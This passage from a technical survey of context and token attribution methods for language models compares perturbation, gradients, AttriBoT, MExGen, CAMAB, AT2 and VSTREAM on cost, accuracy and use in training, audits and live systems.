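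The method can estimate influence by perturbing tokens and measuring the change in the answer, or by computing the gradient in one backward pass. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average benchmark score rose from 51.3 to 53.7 with perturbation and to 53.2 with the gradient. The gradient achieved about four fifths of the gain from perturbation.

Speed matters more here than in an audit, because every response generated during training needs new values. Masking tokens one at a time takes 200 to 500 forward passes per response. A method for span-level causal credit masks whole spans of text and needs only 5 to 10 passes. For the 8-billion-parameter model and 600-token texts, 500 passes take 12 seconds, 10 passes take 0.24 seconds, and a gradient takes about 0.05 seconds. For 1,000 responses, masking with 500 passes each takes 3.3 hours, masking with 10 passes each takes 4 minutes, and computing gradients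 takes 48 seconds.

As in an audit, masking can miss the derivation of a number that the response later copies. Training would then reinforce the copying more than the derivation. Masking a span that contains both would avoid this, but the two are often far apart.

### Does better training mean the scores are right?

A training gain shows that the selected tokens were useful to learn from, but how strongly it supports the scores depends on what they are meant to measure. AlphaToken's values predict how much learning from a token will improve validation performance, so its comparison of the top, random and bottom halves tests that prediction almost directly. But the comparison tests half of all tokens at once, so it provides little evidence about the value of any single token.

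The link is weaker for integrated gradients and for influence on the answer in reinforcement learning. These scores describe what affected an answer, and using them for training assumes that whatever affected the answer is worth imitating or reinforcing. That assumption could be false even if the scores are accurate. Training could also improve despite poor scores, because the selection removes repetitive text. Keeping everything up to the first correct answer requires no attribution, and with greedy output it achieved two thirds of the accuracy gain from the best selection.

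Different scoring methods can also produce similar gains. Perturbation and gradient scores can differ considerably on individual tokens, yet their results on Qwen2.5-7B differ by only half a point. Training averages over many thousands of tokens, so errors on single tokens can cancel if the ranking is right on average. An audit of one response lacks this averaging, so a score that works well for training may still be wrong about the disputed sentence.

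Retraining would be a more direct test. Researchers could pick groups of tokens at random, train with and without each group, and compare the change in validation loss with the sum of the group's token values. This is the training equivalent of checking a linear surrogate on ablations left out of the fit. A few dozen short runs on a small model would be enough to detect a strong relationship, although the result might not hold for a larger model.

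## Cheap scores first, expensive scores where they matter

Most of a long context usually has little effect on the response, so measuring every sentence separately wastes most of the computation. Selective refinement, which TextGenSHAP also uses, scores large units first, discards those with low scores, and measures only the rest in detail. It can miss important text that scores low in the first round, because it never measures discarded units again.

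### Ten paragraphs of ten sentences

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) illustrates the idea with a document of 10 paragraphs, two of which are kept after the first round. Suppose each paragraph has 10 sentences. Ordinary leave-one-out removes each of the 100 sentences in turn and runs the model on the other 99, so the model processes 9,900 sentences in total.

Selective refinement first deletes one paragraph at a time, which takes 10 ablations that each leave 90 sentences to process. It keeps the two paragraphs whose deletion lowers the score most and joins them into a context of 20 sentences. Deleting these sentences one at a time takes 20 ablations of 19 sentences each. The total is 900 + 380 = 1,280 sentences, 7.7 times fewer than without refinement. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked budget, the time falls from 16 seconds to about 2.

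The saving depends on group size and on how many groups we keep. If we keep two groups, the total is 1,990 with groups of 5 sentences and 1,960 with groups of 20. Small groups require many long ablations in the first round, while large ones leave too many sentences for the second. Keeping five of the ten paragraphs instead of two raises the total to 3,350.

The final values describe the shortened context rather than the original, so a sentence that matters only in combination with a discarded paragraph will score too low in the second round.

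### When two paragraphs contain the same fact

Suppose sentence a of the library example is in the third paragraph, sentence b is in the seventh, and the user's question always stays in the context. Deleting either paragraph leaves the score at 8 nats, so both paragraphs get zero. The refinement step then keeps two other paragraphs, perhaps because deleting them happened to lower the score by 0.1 nats, and ranks 20 irrelevant sentences.

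One run on the shortened context reveals the mistake, because the score drops from 8 nats to about 0. The second round needs this run anyway as its starting point, so the check takes no extra computation. If both copies are in the same paragraph, the first round keeps that paragraph, but the second gives each copy a score of zero.

Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates beforehand, since search systems often retrieve the same information more than once. But a search for identical text would miss sentences a and b, which state the closing time in different words. It is safer to delete a random half of the paragraphs in each first-round ablation and fit a linear surrogate to the results. Both copies are missing from about a quarter of the ablations, and each copy's paragraph gets a weight of about 4 nats. With 32 ablations in each round, the model processes about 1,920 sentences,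 still five times fewer than with ordinary leave-one-out.

### AttriBoT's other savings

AttriBoT is designed to reproduce the leave-one-out values of a large target model, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It combines refinement with caching and smaller models.

Caching avoids repeating the same computation. Attention computes a key vector and a value vector for each token, which later tokens use to get information from it. If an ablation deletes the 60th of 100 sentences, the vectors for the first 59 stay the same, so the model can reuse them and process only the last 40. Over all 100 deletions, this halves the computation. The measured speed-up was 1.6 times, and the results are the same apart from rounding errors.

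Refinement assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. For Llama 70B on HotpotQA questions, the two had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that paragraph scores can locate influential sentences, but not that they can locate repeated facts. When a fact is stated in two paragraphs, the paragraph's effect and the sum of its sentences' effects are both zero, which counts as perfect agreement. The same happens when one sentence in a paragraph raises the score by 3 nats and another lowers it by 3.

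A proxy model is a smaller model that scores the response in place of the target model. Its scores need to change in a similar way when text is deleted, but it doesn't need to be able to write the response itself. Sentence values from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter target, and values from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Proxies from a different model family, such as Mistral 7B for a Llama target, gave somewhat less accurate rankings.

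In pruning, the proxy scores every sentence, and the target then rescores only the highest-scoring ones in a shortened context. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those that stood out in the target's own values. Pruning drops the other 15% before the target rescores anything, so the target can't recover them.

The table gives the operation counts for n sentences of T tokens each. The target has P parameters and the proxy has Q. Pruning keeps a fraction α of the sentences, and grouping puts sentences into groups of H and keeps a fraction β of the groups. The last column assumes 100 sentences, a 70-billion-parameter target, an 8-billion-parameter proxy, groups of 10 sentences, and 20% kept.

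| Method | Operations | Speed-up in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2PT · n(n − 1) | 1 |
| Caching | PT · n(n − 1) | 2 |
| Proxy model | 2QT · n(n − 1) | 8.8 |
| Pruning with a proxy | 2PT · n[(α² + Q/P)n − α − Q/P] | 6.6 |
| Grouping | 2PT · n[(β² + 1/H)n − β − 1] | 7.7 |

When methods reduce different parts of the work, their savings multiply. With caching, the two rounds of the example process 450 and 210 sentences, in total one-fifteenth as many as ordinary leave-one-out. Using the 8-billion-parameter proxy for both rounds would raise the saving from 15 times to about 130 times, and using the 1-billion-parameter proxy would raise it to about 1,000 times. In real tests, AttriBoT's combinations achieved savings of more than 300 times.

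These tests used about 3,000 questions with contexts that averaged between 1,249 and 4,116 tokens. Liu and colleagues identified the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out values, then checked how highly each faster method ranked them. For the same computing time, AttriBoT generally did better than ContextCite, attention weights, gradient norms and a measure of similarity in meaning. The exception was with Qwen 2.5 72B, where attention weights did unexpectedly well.

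The comparison favours AttriBoT over ContextCite, because ContextCite estimates average effects over random ablations rather than leave-one-out values. It also doesn't lower a method's score for missing a repeated fact, since such a fact doesn't stand out in the exact values either. A comparison with human-marked evidence on HotpotQA partly avoids the bias towards AttriBoT. AttriBoT's average precision there was only 10% lower than that of exact leave-one-out, at 300 times the speed.

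### Choosing which units to split

AttriBoT removes the low-scoring paragraphs before it measures sentences. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes MExGen, which keeps those paragraphs whole and splits only the important ones into sentences. In the example with 100 sentences, each of the 20 fine ablations would then process 99 sentences instead of 19, raising the total across all ablations from 1,280 to 2,880. But the sentence values would describe the full context.

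MExGen can split paragraphs into sentences, then phrases, then words, using a grammatical parser to find the boundaries. At each level, it rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It then splits a unit only if its rescaled score passes a threshold and is among the k highest. For example, scores of 6, 1, 0 and −2 become 1, −0.25, −0.5 and −1. With a threshold of 0 and k = 3, MExGen splits only the first unit, because the other scores are below the threshold.

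MExGen can score the units by leave-one-out, by a variant of LIME that removes only a few units at a time, or by a local version of the Shapley value. Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change (higher is better). For Llama-3-8B on questions about short passages, the three versions scored 54.9, 56.4 and 57.0. PartitionSHAP, an older method that splits text automatically, scored 38.5 with at least as many model runs. MExGen scored higher in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Plain leave-one-out did almost as well as the more elaborate versions, so the choice of units probably matters more than the scoring rule.

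Hierarchical perturbation, which Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, developed for images, repeats the splitting until the regions are very small:

1. Cover the image with large, overlapping regions and blur out each one in turn.
2. Add the resulting fall in the model's confidence to a map of the image.
3. Split the regions that reach the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest values, and repeat.

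The overlap prevents a boundary from cutting an important feature in half. The midpoint rises quickly when one region dominates, which ends the search sooner but can discard regions of moderate importance. Cooper and colleagues report that their method runs more than 20 times as fast as earlier methods that need no access to a model's internals, and produces maps of similar or better quality.

The company Leap Laboratories adapted the method to prompts in its software library PIZZA. If only one token in a prompt of 1,024 matters, repeated halving without overlap finds it in about 20 ablations. If every token matters, the search discards nothing and needs about twice as many ablations as there are tokens. Overlapping chunks double this to about four times the number of tokens, which matches Leap's worst-case estimate. The method therefore saves work on long prompts with few important tokens,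 but a user can't know in advance whether a prompt is like that.

In one of Leap's examples, a prompt describes a box that contains an apple but is labeled "pencils", and asks what a newcomer will think is inside. GPT-3.5 answered wrongly. The words about the label all had values of 0.08 or 0.09, probably because the search never split that chunk, while "word" in the instruction to answer in one word had a value of 0.31. Changing that instruction led to a better answer.

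### Choosing the next ablation

A bandit algorithm revises its plan after every run, whereas refinement sets its plan after the first round. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines not yet tried.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to sentences with a method called CAMAB, which fits a linear surrogate and also tracks how uncertain each weight is. In every round, CAMAB draws a random value for each weight from its current range of plausible values, keeps the sentences with positive draws, scores the response and updates the weights. At first, this keeps about half the sentences at random. Later, it keeps the clearly helpful sentences in almost every round and the uncertain ones in only some rounds.

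The advantage is largest when few runs are available. The table shows how far deleting the three highest-ranked sentences lowered the response's average log-probability per token, for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA:

| Model runs | CAMAB | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

With 100 runs, KernelSHAP does slightly better than CAMAB. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that broader sampling may be better when runs are plentiful. On news summaries, the two methods were nearly equal even with 40 runs. Through a commercial interface, 100 runs took about 34 seconds per example with CAMAB and 37 with KernelSHAP. But KernelSHAP's runs are independent and could all happen at once, whereas CAMAB needs each result before it can choose the next ablation.

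CAMAB may also have trouble with duplicates. Once both copies of a fact seem to help, it usually keeps both, so it rarely measures the effect of removing both. Pan and colleagues suggest that correlations between the uncertain weights can reveal sentences that can substitute for each other, and show one example with a correlation of 0.18 between two related sentences. This is weak evidence, because the correlations in their algorithm depend on which sentences appeared together, and the measured scores affect them only by influencing which sentences are chosen later.

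### Asking the model where to look

Another method is to prompt the model to rank the parts of its input by importance. This takes one response, but the ranking may be wrong. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rank the parts of news articles by their importance for its summaries, its rankings scored 10.5 and 13.5 on two datasets, compared with 12.7 and 14.1 for the best version of MExGen. The gap was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters.

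Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, use such guesses only as a starting point. The task is deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as two listings for one camera. Their method, Ellmer, uses three different prompts to have the model score the records' words or fields, and keeps the ones that most often appear near the top. An ordinary removal method then tests only this shortlist.

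For single words, the shortlist normally has five entries, which gives only 32 possible subsets. Full records are much longer, averaging 229 tokens in one of the camera datasets. If the model's own scores for the shortlist add up to less than 0.5, Teofili and colleagues lengthen the list. Across three models and ten datasets, they found that the self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Ellmer's explanations were about as good as those from full removal methods and took as little as a tenth of the computation.

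Ellmer can't find an influence that is missing from all three of the model's explanations. This matters in an audit because models' explanations often omit what affected the output, as in the tests where Gemma's rarely mentioned the user's remark. Removing everything outside the shortlist in one extra run would show whether the shortlist is missing something important.

### Learning to predict ablations

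All these methods still run ablations for each new response. AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to learn how far to rely on each attention head, runs them only during training. Its value for a piece of context is

value = Σ θₕ · (attention from the response to the piece in head h)

where the sum covers all heads in all layers. Suppose a model has two heads with learned coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1. One sentence gets attention of 0.3 and 0.1 from them, and another gets 0.05 and 0.6. Their values are 0.25 and 0.10, so the first ranks higher. A plain average of the attention weights would rank the second higher, because it trusts both heads equally.

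To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 forward passes. At the worked budget's 0.16 seconds per pass, that would take about 2.8 hours. Compared with fitting a new surrogate from 32 ablations for every response, the training saves compute after about 2,000 responses.

After training, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. It matched surrogates fitted with many ablations and consistently beat gradients and average attention. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Coefficients trained on tokens also worked for sentences.

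The scores also helped shorten contexts. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. The answers improved, and by more than when they selected passages using a surrogate with 32 ablations. This makes AT2 a good first filter for selective refinement. AT2 may also work better than leave-one-out on duplicates, since a model can attend to both copies of a fact even when deleting either copy alone has no effect.

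### Can the scores guide a live system?

Wu and Deng argue that removal, gradient and Shapley methods suit offline work, including audits, data valuation and selective refinement, better than scoring every token while a system serves users. They have in mind decisions such as which tokens to keep in memory, how long to let a model reason, and what to charge. Their argument has three main premises:

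- Decisions must often come within milliseconds.
- The system has to decide before it knows the response or how useful it will be.
- Accurate scores need extra passes through the model.

They also give a formal argument. Suppose a system can keep B of N tokens, exactly B of them are valuable, and these are scattered at random. If it has time to check k tokens, the expected number of valuable tokens it keeps is at most

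(k + B) · B / N

With 1,000 tokens, room for 100 and time to check 50, the limit is 15 of the 100 valuable tokens. This limit applies when the unchecked tokens all look alike. In practice, attention weights provide clues about which ones are valuable, and relevant text is often concentrated in a few paragraphs, so one ablation can check many tokens together. Wu and Deng state their result only for exact decisions about single tokens, and they list approximate scores and larger units among the ways around it.

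The time limit matters most for decisions made at every token. In the worked budget, a single ablation takes 160 milliseconds, as long as generating up to 20 tokens. But Wu and Deng note that some decisions, such as which model should handle a request, are made only once per request. Showing a user the sources of a finished answer is even less urgent. AttriBoT can identify them 30 times faster than the target model generates the response. For HotpotQA, where generation took 18 seconds of processor time, that would be about 0.6 seconds.

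AttriBoT needs the response before it can score anything, which is a more serious obstacle. By then, the system has already processed the whole context and generated the answer, so the scores can't save any of that work. They can still help to check the answer before the user sees it, or to shorten the context for a second attempt.

AT2 also needs text that has already been written, but it can score each sentence of a response as soon as the model finishes it. VSTREAM, introduced in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026), does this for models that reason about images. It scores regions of the image after each reasoning step while the model writes the next one. On one set of image questions, a measure of how much these scores shifted between regions helped predict failures after 30% of the reasoning, with a predictive score of 0.69, where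 0.5 is chance. That is too weak to stop a response automatically, but it could help decide which responses to check with a slower method.

A system that must free memory also has to predict which tokens the rest of the response will use, and scores from past steps can miss some of them. A passage with no influence so far may contain the figure that the model needs in its last sentence.

Scoring tokens no longer always requires extra passes through the model. VSTREAM uses attention weights that the model computes anyway and took 0.024 seconds per ten generated tokens with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 2.6 seconds for AttnLRP. Both ranked the image regions about equally well, with average scores of 0.72 and 0.71. These scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because random values scored 0.31, when their rank correlation should average about zero.

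Learned predictors avoid the extra passes, but Wu and Deng warn that a predictor trained on one model or workload may fail on another. Kang and colleagues tested this by training VSTREAM on one kind of task and using it on others. It usually kept 75% to 90% of its score, but this overstates how well it transfers because random values also score high. On documents, a predictor trained on documents scored 0.70, one trained on mathematics scored 0.54, and random values scored 0.32, so the mathematics predictor kept only 58% of the advantage over random values. Training on a mixture of tasks restored the full score.

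For text, AT2's results with general training data suggest that changing tasks is a smaller problem. Changing models is harder to work around, because each coefficient belongs to one head of one model. A new model therefore needs new ablations, but these take only a few hours of computation, which is little for a service that handles millions of requests.

Some text doesn't need live scoring. Wu and Deng suggest scoring system prompts, tool descriptions and frequently retrieved passages offline and reusing the results. For a system prompt of 100 sentences, leave-one-out on 50 typical requests would take about 13 minutes at 16 seconds each. The live system then only has to look up the averages. An average can be misleading for a rarely needed instruction, such as one about medical emergencies, which may have no effect on any of the 50 requests but be essential for the next one.
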